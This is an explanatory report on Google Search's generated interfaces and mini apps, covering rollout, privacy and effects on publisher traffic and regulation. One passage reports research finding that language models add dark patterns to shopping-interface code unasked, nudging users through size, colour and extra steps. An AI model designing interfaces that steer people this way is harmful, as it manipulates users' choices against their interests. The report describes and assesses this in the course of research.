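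Human developers don't set a high standard for accessibility. Huq and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models wrote slightly more accessible code than people did. In Search, though, the alternative to a generated interface is often a Markdown answer, whose headings and lists already provide most of what a screen reader needs.

The study didn't include any Google models, and it covered whole websites, which have more elements to get wrong than a single answer. Search also has a safeguard that these agents lacked, because it assembles pages partly from components. Google can give a standard slider a proper label and good contrast once for every page that uses it. Anything the model writes itself, such as a drawing of a watch, lacks this protection. A blind user would need a description of that drawing that changed as the gears moved, which is much harder to provide than a label.

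### Deceptive design

A "dark pattern" is an interface design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a bright "Accept" button beside a barely visible "Decline". Models can learn these designs from the web pages in their training data. According to *SusBench* (2025), earlier research found models adding them to interface code without being asked.

*Deception at Scale* (2025) examined about 1,000 parts of shopping websites that language models had written and compared them with human designs. The models relied less on social pressure than human designers did, but they more often forced users to take an extra step or used size, colour and position to push them towards one option. The researchers suggest that models favour attention-grabbing elements because these are common in their training data or easy to code.

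Shopping sites are a natural place for such tricks, so the results may exaggerate the problem for ordinary questions. They also come from early 2025 and don't concern Google's system. But a mortgage page could easily do something similar by accident. If it showed the 30-year payment of $1,799 in large green figures and the $347,500 of total interest in small grey type, it would favour the longer loan, and fact-checking wouldn't catch the problem because every number would be correct.

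### Learning from generated visuals

Google's own education study had no ratings from students, but *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) reports an experiment with students. Researchers at two institutions compared AI-generated visualisations for beginner programmers with carefully matched text explanations.

The visualisations sometimes helped with immediate learning, depending on the topic and institution, but the benefit didn't carry over to exams. At one institution, students who used the visualisations were more actively engaged by the end of the course, and the effect on immediate learning varied with how students tended to engage with the material.

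The experiment covers only one subject, and its visualisations may have been less interactive than Google's simulations, so it can't show whether Google's would teach more. Exams are also a demanding measure, since the results depend on months of other work. Someone who asks Search how a watch works may only want to understand it for a few minutes, and a short-term gain is enough for that.

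## What reached users after the announcement

Google has largely kept its promise about generative UI. By August 2026, people around the world who searched in English could get generated interfaces in AI Mode. But in early December, more than six months after the announcement, there was still no sign of a release for mini apps.

| Feature | What Google promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Generative UI in AI Mode, US subscribers | Announced and released together | Released on 18 November 2025 |
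| Generative UI in AI Mode, everyone in the US | "Soon" (November 2025) | Released on 17 December 2025 |
| Generative UI in AI Mode, everyone | Summer 2026 | Available worldwide in English by 19 August 2026 |
| Generative UI in AI Overviews | No specific promise in May 2026 | Rollout under way by 19 August 2026; no notice of completion on record |
| Information agents | Summer 2026, subscribers first | AI Ultra subscribers in June 2026; apparently everyone in September |
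| Mini apps, US subscribers first | "In the coming months" (May 2026) | No release on record by early December 2026 |

### From subscribers to everyone

The first version of generative UI required a subscription. Google's blog post by Leviathan and colleagues says that generative UI in AI Mode was available to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, confirming Android Authority's (2025) launch-day report that access would start with them. Search Engine Journal, however, wrote in August 2026 that Google had tied the Gemini 3 Pro model to its paid plans in the US but hadn't said that generative UI itself needed one.

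Google dropped the subscription requirement after 29 days, opening Gemini 3 Pro in Search to everyone in the US on 17 December 2025. Anyone who selected "Thinking with 3 Pro" from the menu could get interactive tools and simulations, though subscribers kept higher usage limits. 9to5Google (2025) described the release as Gemini 3 Pro "with its generative UI".

Americans already had free, limited access when Google promised generative UI to "everyone in Search" the following May. For them, an interface could now appear without their having to choose a model from the menu. The promise mattered more to people in other countries, who had been waiting for access since November.

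Falling costs probably made it easier to keep giving away long pages of code, which are expensive to generate. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors in July that the cost of an AI Mode response had dropped to its lowest level since launch. Pichai gave no amount, and the claim covers all AI Mode responses, most of which were presumably text.

Google announced on 19 August that generative UI had launched globally in English in AI Mode and had started to reach AI Overviews. The launch came in the summer, as promised, but it covered only searches in English, although Google had said the feature would be available to everyone.

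It is less clear whether the AI Overviews rollout finished. Search Engine Journal reported that full availability would come within weeks, but Google doesn't appear to have announced that it was complete. In a late November list of its latest Search innovations, Google invited people to "get interactive visuals right in Search", but didn't say in which languages or whether every AI Overview user was included. The rollout may well have finished without an announcement, as many of Google's do.

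### The autumn models

Google next changed the models behind the answers. On 12 November, Stein announced in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) that the new model was coming to Search globally, with "more helpful, visual, and intuitive responses". Newsroom America's summary of the post, *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026), lists more images, structured responses, comparison tables and custom tools.

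Only the custom tools are generated programs like the watch simulation. A table comparing two laptops is useful, but a Markdown answer could include one too. Google doesn't seem to have published figures on how often each kind of answer appeared before and after the change, so Hydrogen may have produced many more tables and hardly any more tools.

It is also uncertain whether the tools now work in languages other than English. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) told readers to expect interactive tools in every language that AI Mode supports. Newsroom America says only that the model's richer understanding of language applies to all those languages. A model could understand a question in Spanish and still answer it in text. Sood may be right, but the narrower reading is safer until Google says that generative UI itself is available in other languages.

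Southern reported that Hydrogen also answers the hardest questions in AI Overviews. Other overviews presumably come from faster, cheaper models. A search for "ph scale" seems easy, so one of those models might generate the interactive graphic it brings up.

Paying subscribers can choose stronger models. Gemini 4 Argon was reportedly available in AI Mode only to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Ultra subscribers could also select Gemini 4 Carbon from 10 November, within daily limits (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). The simulation feature is free, but subscribers may get better simulations because better models have tended to write better pages. Nobody seems to have compared the simulations that subscribers and free users get.

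### Interfaces that appear unasked

The move to AI Overviews matters because people reach them through an ordinary search, without choosing a conversation with an AI model. People in AI Mode have made that choice. In November 2025 they also had to pick a slower model from a menu, so they had some reason to expect a wait and an unusual answer.

AI Overviews also have a much larger audience than AI Mode. In May, Google reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode. Even if every AI Mode user also sees overviews, roughly 1.5 billion people see overviews and don't use AI Mode. Far fewer than that will have seen a generated interface, because the feature is limited to English and many overviews contain only text.

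The larger figure may also include some reluctant users. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* is by one such user, who hides AI Overviews with a browser extension called Bye Bye, Google AI.

Newer figures give little information about users. In July, Pichai repeated that AI Mode had passed 1 billion users, without giving a more precise number. In *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Kanchwala reported from Alphabet's October results that AI features were driving the strongest annual growth in search queries for five years. That growth could come from the same people searching more often. The "one billion" in several headlines that autumn refers to the Gemini app, Google's separate chatbot, which Rijo reported had grown from 650 million monthly users a year earlier.

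AI Overviews and AI Mode are also becoming harder to tell apart. In July, Pichai described them as "one seamless Search experience", in which a follow-up question beneath an overview leads into AI Mode. Some people may therefore be using AI Mode without having chosen to try it, and future user counts for each product could be less informative than the figures from May.

The most useful number is missing altogether. Google still hasn't said which queries produce an interface or how often one appears.

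The number of generated interfaces Google shows depends on the missing rate, which is the share of AI Overviews that contain one. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI Overview user sees ten overviews a month, or 25 billion in total. If one in a thousand contained a generated interface, Google would show 25 million of them a month. If one in fifty did, it would show 500 million.

Outsiders could estimate how often Google Search generates an interface by running ordinary searches and counting the results that include one, but they would need a very large sample. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a researcher who tried 1,000 random queries would have about a 37% chance of finding none (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). The researcher would also have to repeat the searches in different countries and on different days, since a rollout reaches some people before others.

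### The pH example

Google's main example in August was a lesson on acidity. A student types "ph scale" into the ordinary search box, and an interactive visual appears in the AI Overview. *Google Search is adding Gemini Notebook and 3D visual tools* (Payne, 2026) describes it as a slider that shows how acidity and alkalinity change. A screenshot Google supplied to the press shows vinegar on the scale.

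The student then asks to see citrus fruits on the scale. This follow-up goes to AI Mode, which creates what Google calls "a customized experience just for your question". Payne describes the visual as updating, but Google's wording suggests that AI Mode makes a new one. A new visual might not keep the settings of a student who had already adjusted the controls.

The subject suits an interactive graphic better than it may seem to. The pH of a liquid depends on its concentration of hydrogen ions, which chemists write as [H⁺] and measure in moles per litre:

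pH = −log₁₀[H⁺]

Because the pH scale is logarithmic, each step down means ten times the concentration of hydrogen ions. Beginners often miss this because the numbers on the scale are evenly spaced. If lemon juice has a pH of 2.3 and orange juice has a pH of 3.7, they are only 1.4 steps apart, but the lemon juice has 10^1.4, or about 25, times the concentration of hydrogen ions.

On a 14-centimetre scale running from pH 0 to 14, the two juices would be 1.4 centimetres apart and look rather similar. Most other citrus fruits would fall in the same small stretch, so pictures of five fruits would sit almost on top of each other. A well-designed follow-up would enlarge that part of the scale and let the student compare concentrations as well as pH values.

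The follow-up also needs different information. A model can easily supply the formula from its training because it is the same in every textbook. But the pH of an orange varies with its variety and ripeness, so marking each fruit with a single dot would suggest too much precision. A short band showing each fruit's pH range, with a link to the source, would be more accurate.

A student can check the basics in a few seconds. Moving the slider from pH 3 to pH 2 should multiply the hydrogen ion concentration by ten, and pure water at room temperature should be at pH 7. If the slider instead adds a fixed amount of acidity at each step, the student could learn the mistake that the graphic should correct.

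Google presents the overview and the follow-up as two levels of the same service. The division makes sense because millions of students probably need much the same picture of the pH scale, while very few want one with citrus fruits. Google could in principle generate a good version of the common picture once, check it and show it to everybody, much as it does with the old calculator. In its November list, however, Google says that Search builds interactive visuals "in real time" for each question.

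Payne and Search Engine Journal both based their accounts of the example on Google's post and images, and neither reports testing it. Independent hands-on reports of generative UI in Search seem to be scarce, so basic facts about daily use are unknown, including how long the pH graphic takes to appear and how often it contains an error.

The same August post announced practice quizzes, a less experimental kind of interactive answer. They became available worldwide in English, for free, in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Search draws on material from test-preparation companies such as The Princeton Review, explains each answer and links to further reading. Students therefore have more reason to trust these quizzes than a simulation whose formula came from the model alone.

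### What Google has shown of mini apps

Everything known about mini apps still dates from May. Search Engine Land's report on the announcement included Google's demonstration of a custom tracker.

Tom's Guide's *Google Search just got the biggest makeover in nearly 30 years* (2026) adds meal plans and calendar events to the reviews, maps and weather that Google listed for its fitness tracker. The calendar events may come later, since Google said in May that people would "soon" be able to connect Google Calendar to AI Mode and still used "soon" in its list of Search features in late November.

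Google said much less about its other two examples, planning a wedding and managing a home move. A wedding dashboard might show the guest list, deposits paid, money left and venue reviews. One for a home move might list quotes from removal firms and the dates for changing the address on bank accounts and transferring the electricity.

Most of the valuable information in these dashboards would come from the user. For example, anyone can look up what florists in Leeds charge, but only the couple know they have already paid one £200.

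### What a returning tool needs

A program that people return to has to save its state, meaning everything that would otherwise be lost when it restarts. A fitness tracker's state includes the user's runs and goals, and perhaps their choice of kilometres or miles.

The simplest place to keep a user's entries is the browser's storage, which the published prototype doesn't allow. Entries there stay on one device, so a run recorded on a phone wouldn't appear on a laptop, and clearing the browser's data could erase a year of exercise records. A service that works across devices has to keep the entries on a server and connect them to an account. Google plans to start with subscribers, so every early user will at least have an account.

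Google didn't say whether people could share mini apps, though some tasks involve more than one person. Two people usually plan a wedding, for example, and both will want to change the guest list. A shared app would need permissions and a way to handle conflicting changes, such as one partner deleting a guest while the other assigns that guest to a table.

The outside data also has to stay current. A forecast that Search retrieved on Monday is no use for planning a run on Thursday, so the tracker must request a new one each time the user opens it or on a schedule. But an app should leave some data unchanged. If a photographer quoted a couple £1,500 in March and now advertises £1,800, the app should keep the £1,500 quote in their budget and perhaps mention the new price separately.

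Editing is probably the hardest part for a tool whose code a model writes. Suppose a user has recorded 20 runs of 5 kilometres each, and the tracker has stored each distance as the number 5. The user then asks for miles. If the model changes the column heading to "miles" but doesn't convert the old entries, the total will read 100 miles instead of about 62.

A one-off page can't fail this way because it has no past entries to misread. Software developers face the problem whenever they change how a program stores its data, so they convert the old records, test the result and keep a backup. A mini app would need the same care each time its owner asked for a small change, but the owner probably wouldn't know to request that care. Storing the unit with every distance would prevent this error, and an undo button that restores both the code and the entries would help with many others.

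People also need to be able to delete a mini app. The program, the user's entries, the conversation in which the user requested the app and any backup copies may all be stored in different places, so removing the app from a list wouldn't necessarily delete them all.

Google explained in its I/O recap that people can create an information agent by adding "keep me updated" to a search, and can see their active agents in a side panel in AI Mode. The recap's paragraph on mini apps has no similar instructions for finding, changing or removing one.

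### Whether anyone can use one yet

By early December 2026, no record could be found of a mini app release to US subscribers or anyone else, nor any hands-on reports. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) and its late November list of its latest Search features both include interactive visuals in Search but not mini apps.

Google probably hasn't made the feature generally available to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, since it would likely have advertised that on a page about the newest features in Search. Some subscribers could still have access through a limited test that escaped notice, because Google often tests features with small groups before announcing them.

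Google hasn't broken a firm promise, because "in the coming months" has no deadline, but its information agents reached users much faster. *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Information Agents To Ultra Subscribers* (Southern, 2026) reported their release in June in all AI Mode languages and markets. In late September, *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google was opening monitoring in AI Mode, apparently the same feature, to all users worldwide. An agent that watches for new flats and sends a message doesn't need its own interface to be useful, which may have made it easier to release.

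Canvas already gives people part of what they would need for a custom tracker in Search. Gadget Hacks' *Google Search AI Mode Interactive Diagrams* reported in June that anyone in the US could open it from a menu in AI Mode, in English and without a subscription, and describe a tool or dashboard. Canvas then builds a working prototype in a side panel using live web data. The user can inspect the code and ask for changes.

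Canvas sounds much like a mini app, and people already use it for wedding budgets. Google's description of mini apps in May emphasized fresh data and returning to the tool, so the main improvements may come after the first day of use. It is hard to say how much a mini app would add until both are available to compare.

Google has released other features that a mini app could use. Notebooks, which came to AI Mode in August, keep a user's documents, web articles and earlier conversations together and sync with the Gemini app. They store material for the model to read, but Google doesn't say that they can run programs. They were unavailable in the European Economic Area at launch. Monitoring can check the web in the background, but it delivers updates and doesn't maintain a dashboard.

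Google hasn't given a reason for the delay, so any explanation is a guess. Since so many of the parts are in place, the delay probably has more to do with making them work together reliably than with writing the code for a tracker. Google may also have changed its plans and decided to add the same abilities to Canvas or notebooks under a different name. Rijo reported in October that Pichai wanted to bring more agentic features to Search next, such as bookings and purchases.

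### Personal data

In its May posts on mini apps, Google didn't say how it would store or use what people enter. The nearest guidance concerns Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets AI Mode draw on a person's Gmail and Google Photos. Google says users choose whether and when to connect these apps, which they can do in the search personalisation settings, according to its *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*. The feature began as an experiment for US subscribers with personal accounts. By May, Google was expanding it to nearly 200 countries and territories, with no subscription required.

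Those controls cover what AI Mode can read from other Google products, but not what would happen to a weight or a knee injury that someone types into a fitness tracker. Before entering such details, a person might reasonably want to know how long Google keeps them, whether Google uses them to train models, and whether they disappear along with the tracker.

Mini apps could hold other people's information as well. A wedding guest list has names and addresses, and dietary needs can reveal a guest's religion or health. The guests wouldn't have agreed to any of Google's settings. A dashboard for a house move would show when the old home will be empty, which is a good reason to keep it private.

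Advertising is a concern because Reid has said that conversations with Search help Google show better ads. In October, Pichai described the company's approach to AI in Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization", Rijo reported. A wedding dashboard would give Google the date, the town and the couple's remaining budget, which could be valuable to advertisers such as local photographers. In its May posts, Google neither proposes using mini app entries for advertising nor rules it out.

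## What happens to the websites that made the tools

A student who gets a working pH scale from Search may never visit the chemistry site that already had one. The site's version is on a tool page, which people visit mainly to use something, such as a calculator, converter or simulator, rather than to read. The site's owner probably sells advertising or hopes visitors will become customers, and both depend on people visiting.

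Article publishers have complained for some time that AI Overviews keep readers on Google. In August 2026, when generated interfaces began to appear in those overviews, Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal extended the argument to tools, writing that the interfaces compete with pages people use, just as summaries compete with pages people read.

Tool pages used to have some protection from written overviews, which could explain how mortgages work but didn't give people controls for trying different interest rates. Generative UI can now supply those controls. Southern had no traffic figures showing that tool pages were already losing visitors as a result, and relied partly on Google's finding that raters preferred generated pages to top search results.

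### Which tools Search can rebuild

Southern's article separates tools by what they need to work. The easiest to reproduce apply public mathematics to ordinary inputs. Tools that depend on private data, a login or a connection to an outside service may be much harder to reproduce. Three financial and everyday tools show how accurate this distinction is.

| Tool | What it needs | Can Search rebuild it? |
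|---|---|---|
| Unit converter | Fixed definitions | Yes, and Google has had its own for many years |
| Mortgage calculator | A public formula and the user's figures, perhaps with a current average rate | Yes, though the code may contain mistakes |
| Lender's live quote | The lender's prices and rules, and the applicant's financial details | Only the form, unless the lender supplies the answer |

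Among unit-conversion sites, generative UI mainly threatens those that offer unusual conversions, because Google's own converter already covers the common ones. Converting American cups to grams, for example, requires a different figure for each ingredient, since a cup of flour weighs about 125 grams and a cup of sugar about 200. A small cookery site could attract visitors with a converter like that, but the weights are public, and a model could build the same tool on request.

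The mortgage calculator is the clearest case of overlap, because its formula fits on one line and the user supplies most of the numbers. An established site may have tested its code more carefully and included local rules, such as the Canadian method of compounding. But users can't see these advantages from the results page and will often use the calculator already in front of them.

A live quote is different because the lender sets the rate. At an average rate of 6%, the 30-year loan from the earlier example costs about $1,799 a month. A lender that looks at the applicant's credit record and offers 6.2% would charge about $1,837. Even if Search copied the lender's form perfectly, it could not produce the second figure or promise anyone a loan at that rate.

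The lender could still lose visitors. Many companies offer a free calculator so people see their name before they are ready to buy, and Southern makes the same point about software firms with free converters and graders (tools that score something, such as a website). Someone who works out the payment on Google may ask a different lender for the quote. So a business can lose the page that brought in its customers even if its main product is safe.

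Southern also warns that the boundary could move, since Google has announced mini apps that last longer than a single answer. Search might eventually fetch live quotes too. Google can use the mortgage formula without anyone's permission, but it would need the lender's cooperation to fetch live quotes, and the lender could ask for something in return.

### Clicks with and without an AI Overview

Studies of AI Overviews are the closest evidence on how generated interfaces might affect website traffic. The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed browsing records from 900 American adults for March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1%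 of visits.

Those percentages alone don't prove that overviews reduce clicks, because Google doesn't show overviews at random. In the Pew data, they appeared more often for longer searches and searches that began with a question word. Someone who asks how many feet are in a mile may not need to click anything, whereas someone who types the name of a bank usually wants to visit its website.

A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Imagine that quick questions lead to a click 5% of the time and all other searches 20% of the time, whether or not there is an overview. If quick questions make up 80% of the searches with overviews but only a third of those without, the click rates are:

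With an overview: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

Without an overview: 1/3 × 5% + 2/3 × 20% = 15%

These are Pew's figures, produced by overviews that have no effect at all.

Chapekis and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to account for the length and wording of each search and for differences between people. For a simple keyword search, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared. This makes a real effect more likely, but the model can't account for everything that matters, such as whether a question has a one-word answer. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview. They say they can't make causal claims.

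### A randomised experiment

An experiment avoids the problem by randomly choosing who sees the overviews. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). Participants installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, it also removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of the people in this group and the group that saw ordinary results noticed no change or weren't sure.

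For searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on unpaid results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overviews were hidden. Overviews therefore reduced these clicks by about 38%. People clicked on no unpaid results in 72% of searches with the overview and 54% without it. In a revised version of the study, which the researchers summarised for ProMarket, the reduction in clicks is 39.8%.

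On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups behaved almost identically, with 0.63 and 0.66 clicks. The overviews therefore very likely caused the difference on the other searches. Pew's gap of 47% was somewhat larger than the experimental effect, though the two studies counted clicks differently and took place almost a year apart.

Nearly all the loss came from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. Agarwal and Sen didn't randomize the positions, so differences between the searches may explain part of this pattern. It still suggests that tool pages could be hurt if Search puts its own calculator first.

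Google has argued that some of the lost visits were "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page and quickly goes back. If so, hiding the overviews should have made searching more annoying, yet participants without them were just as satisfied. Search Engine Journal considered this a problem for Google's argument, and it is, though a survey at the end of two weeks could easily miss a few wasted visits. The finding also might not apply to generated tools, because people might miss a working calculator more than a paragraph of text.

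The overall effect depends on how often overviews appear, and in the experiment they appeared in 42% of searches. If the remaining searches average 0.63 clicks, the average across all searches falls from about 0.62 to 0.53 clicks, a reduction of about 16%. Participants didn't make up for this by searching more, and their clicks on ads stayed about the same.

A third group had to use AI Mode for every search. Many removed the extension or got around it, and those who stayed clicked on far fewer websites than the ordinary group. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that the dropouts make this result unreliable. The result is still relevant to generated tools, which appeared in AI Mode first.

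### What happened to Wikipedia

The experiment followed searchers, so it can't show what happened to any particular website. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles. Google introduced overviews in the US in May 2024 but didn't start rolling them out in the European Union until 2025.

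| Average monthly visits from search, per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Comparing only the English articles before and after overviews would overstate the effect, because the German articles also lost visitors, perhaps due to the season or a general move away from search. The English articles kept 84.3% of their visits, and would have kept 89.2% if they had followed the German trend. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives about 94.5%, so the loss linked to overviews is about 5.5%. The same comparison with French gives 4.8%.

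This is much smaller than the 38% in the experiment, but the experiment counted only searches with an overview, while the Wikipedia figure also includes searches without one, other search engines and readers in countries that didn't yet have the feature. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If the whole loss had occurred there, it would be 12% to 14% of American visits from search, which is fairly close to the 16% calculated from the experiment.

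Something other than the feature could have reduced English traffic at the same time in the Wikipedia study, such as faster adoption of chatbots in the US. The experiment avoids this weakness. The Wikipedia study's strength is its scale, since it covers the real release of the feature and millions of visits.

Not every site loses. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite another study that found more comments and more people commenting on Reddit after exposure to overviews, which often link to that site. A discussion forum gives people a reason to continue past the summary. Someone who has just used a generated calculator probably has less reason to open a calculator on another website, except to check the answer.

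### Google's objections to the traffic studies

In August 2025, Google responded to reports of falling traffic. According to Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*, the company called click volume "relatively stable" and said that third-party reports often relied on "flawed methodologies", isolated examples or changes that came before its AI features.

Some popular examples have these problems. UCLA Anderson Review mentions that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews didn't reach the American public until May 2024, two-thirds of the way through that period, so they can't have caused the whole loss. Marketing firms' averages are also hard to interpret. Ahrefs, which sells search data, found that top-ranking pages had a 58% lower click-through rate when an overview appeared, but that comparison has the same problem as Pew's.

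However, Google's criticism doesn't apply to a randomised experiment, and its own statement contained no figures. Pixel Envy also pointed out that if clicks are stable while searches rise, there are fewer clicks per search. Google's total clicks could therefore stay the same while a typical site gets fewer visitors each time it appears in the results.

The click-through rate on searches with overviews rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, according to data from the agency Seer Interactive reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026). That was still below the 3.2% recorded in January 2025. The cause of the rise isn't clear from the data, and Google may have changed which searches get an overview during those months.

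Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* also says that Google has added more links to its AI answers, with previews of the linked sites. Pew's 1% figure predates these changes and may now be too low. But more links will probably help articles more than tools. A reader might open a cited article for more detail, but someone who already has a working calculator has less reason to follow a link that mainly offers another one.

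### The missing evidence on tool pages

None of these studies reports separate results for tool pages. Agarwal and Sen plan to analyse different types of query in a later version, but they collected their data in January and February 2026, months before generated interfaces began to appear in AI Overviews. A calculator site that kept its visitors then may have been competing only with text.

Another general experiment of the same size might not help much. The earlier one recorded about 70,000 searches in its two main groups. If one search in a thousand produced an interface, only about 70 searches would be relevant, split between the groups. Researchers would do better to recruit people who often use calculators or educational simulations. Their extension could remove the generated interface but leave the written overview in place, which would isolate the effect of the interface.

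It is unclear whether tool websites will lose visitors at first. Generated tools may take longer to appear than text, so people who dislike waiting might click an ordinary result. Some users will also distrust a calculator they have never seen before. But an interface can satisfy someone whom a paragraph couldn't, so a tool page could lose visitors it kept throughout the first two years of AI Overviews.

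### What site owners can measure

Site owners have had trouble even measuring the effect of text overviews. In June 2026, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a report on how often a site's pages appeared in AI features. Owners could sort these appearances, called impressions, by page, country, device and date. The report didn't show how many people clicked or separate generated interfaces from ordinary AI Overviews.

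On 1 December, Google added clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that the update also includes groups of related queries and a site's share of AI impressions, but Southern described these two as still to come.

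A British regulation probably influenced the timing. On 3 June, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI features in Search within six months (CMA, *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, 2026). The new figures arrived two days before the deadline. A month earlier, Google had told Search Engine Journal that it had nothing to announce (Southern, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*, 2026).

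*Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports an early check of ten sites, in which the combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search. Google, however, says that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall.

Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked that claim against a selection of websites and found it untrue of most of them. AI impressions had risen on every site, but click-through rates had fallen on most. Wilson-Beales admits that these sites aren't a fair sample of the web, and neither are ten sites. Google may be right about its half, but both checks suggest that greater visibility doesn't necessarily bring more readers.

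Even perfectly accurate click figures would leave out people who no longer need to visit. For example, a mortgage calculator might get 2,000 clicks a month from 10,000 searches. If Google started showing its own calculator on half of those searches, clicks from that half might fall from 1,000 to 600, with 100 of those 600 coming through a link beside the generated tool. The new report would show 5,000 AI impressions and 100 clicks, a rate of 2%, but not the 400 lost visits.

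If the generated calculator didn't link to the site, the report would show no AI impressions, because it counts one only when a page from the site appears in the AI feature. The site might lose even more visitors in that case, so an empty report doesn't prove that a tool page is unaffected.

The second gap remains because the December figures combine AI Overviews with AI Mode, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that Google counts generated interfaces separately. Publishers had asked the CMA for at least separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google replied that people move between the two in one continuous experience and that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time. The CMA accepted combined figures as sufficient.

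Southern's August article recommends that owners watch the ordinary search data for their tools. If a calculator keeps its impressions and ranking but loses clicks, a new competitor on the results page is one possible cause. A site with the same calculator in English and German could copy the Wikipedia study by comparing the two versions, since Google has confirmed generative UI in Search only for English. Until the generated tools reach German users too, a larger fall in clicks on the English version after August would suggest that those tools are contributing to the loss.

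### The opt-out and its limits

In June, Google also began testing a control in Search Console that lets site owners keep their links and content out of its AI features. The control stops Search from using the site for grounding, which means giving web pages to the model as a basis for its answer. Google started with some site owners in the UK. By August the control was reaching sites elsewhere, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026).

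A site that opts out gives up all impressions and visits from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google says it won't use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search, and the CMA's order forbids it from undermining the opt-out in that way. Some of those visitors may still arrive through an ordinary link, so Wilson-Beales advises publishers to treat their AI clicks as traffic at risk rather than traffic they would certainly lose.

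Wilson-Beales mentions reports that news sites could also lose their place in the Top Stories box when it appears inside an AI Overview. Google hasn't confirmed these reports.

Opting out keeps a news site's articles out of the answer, but it gives a site with a mortgage calculator much less protection. The model learned the payment formula in training, and many textbooks and other websites contain it. Search can look up a current interest rate on another site and generate the same calculator. The site that opted out would lose its link without removing the generated calculator.

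The CMA's decision doesn't change this, because it covers only the content that Google collects from a publisher's own site for Search. Google must let publishers withhold new material from training and grounding, but it doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned, and it may keep using open-source datasets. Stricter rules on either point would help newspapers more than calculator sites, because a calculator site can't withhold the arithmetic its tool uses.

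The opt-out is more useful to a site with information of its own. A lender could withhold its rates, and a cookery site could withhold ingredient weights it has measured itself. Search might find similar figures elsewhere, but they could be less accurate or older.

The CMA requires Google to give site owners page-level control by early March 2027, nine months after its decision. Google had objected that this would require constant crawling and give users an inconsistent experience, but it later told the regulator that the change was feasible. A finance site could then withhold its original research and leave its calculators eligible for links, or the reverse. It still couldn't allow text summaries while refusing generated interfaces, because the CMA didn't require separate controls for each feature.

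### Payment and bargaining power

Several publishers told the CMA that they can't realistically opt out while AI Overviews are so prominent. A publisher that did would lose its links, and Google could base its answer on a competitor. Some wanted the regulator to move faster on fair terms, including payment. Many also preferred separate crawlers (programs that collect web pages) for ordinary search and AI, because they thought this would make it easier to trust that Google was respecting their choices.

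The CMA decided that separate crawlers would be about as effective as the controls but less proportionate. It expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' negotiating position and says it may take further measures to secure "a fair exchange of value". It also noted Google's announcement of 19 May and promised to monitor the changes. The decision applies to AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, so it gives an American calculator site no rights over AI answers shown to people in the US.

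Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine company Condé Nast, has told its teams to plan as if they will get no visitors from search, though Lynch expects a small percentage. On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* broadcast the remark with a reply from Pichai, who said that publishers are adapting as people's habits change and that Google remains committed to connecting users with the web.

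Google usually supports that commitment by citing the number of visitors it sends to websites. The company says it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day, Eadicicco reported. More recently, it has claimed billions of clicks a week through AI Search. These totals don't show whether the number is rising or falling, or how many clicks there would be without the AI answers. If "billions" a week meant two billion, that would be less than one click a week for each of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews in a month.

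A site can lose visits without losing business. Langenback told Eadicicco that clients were getting less traffic but that the remaining visitors were more likely to buy something, book an appointment or request a quote. This would help a lender that offers a calculator only to find borrowers, but not a site that earns money from each visit through advertisements beside its calculator. The CMA also expects Google to identify visits that come from AI features, which would let publishers test Langenback's observation against their own sales figures.

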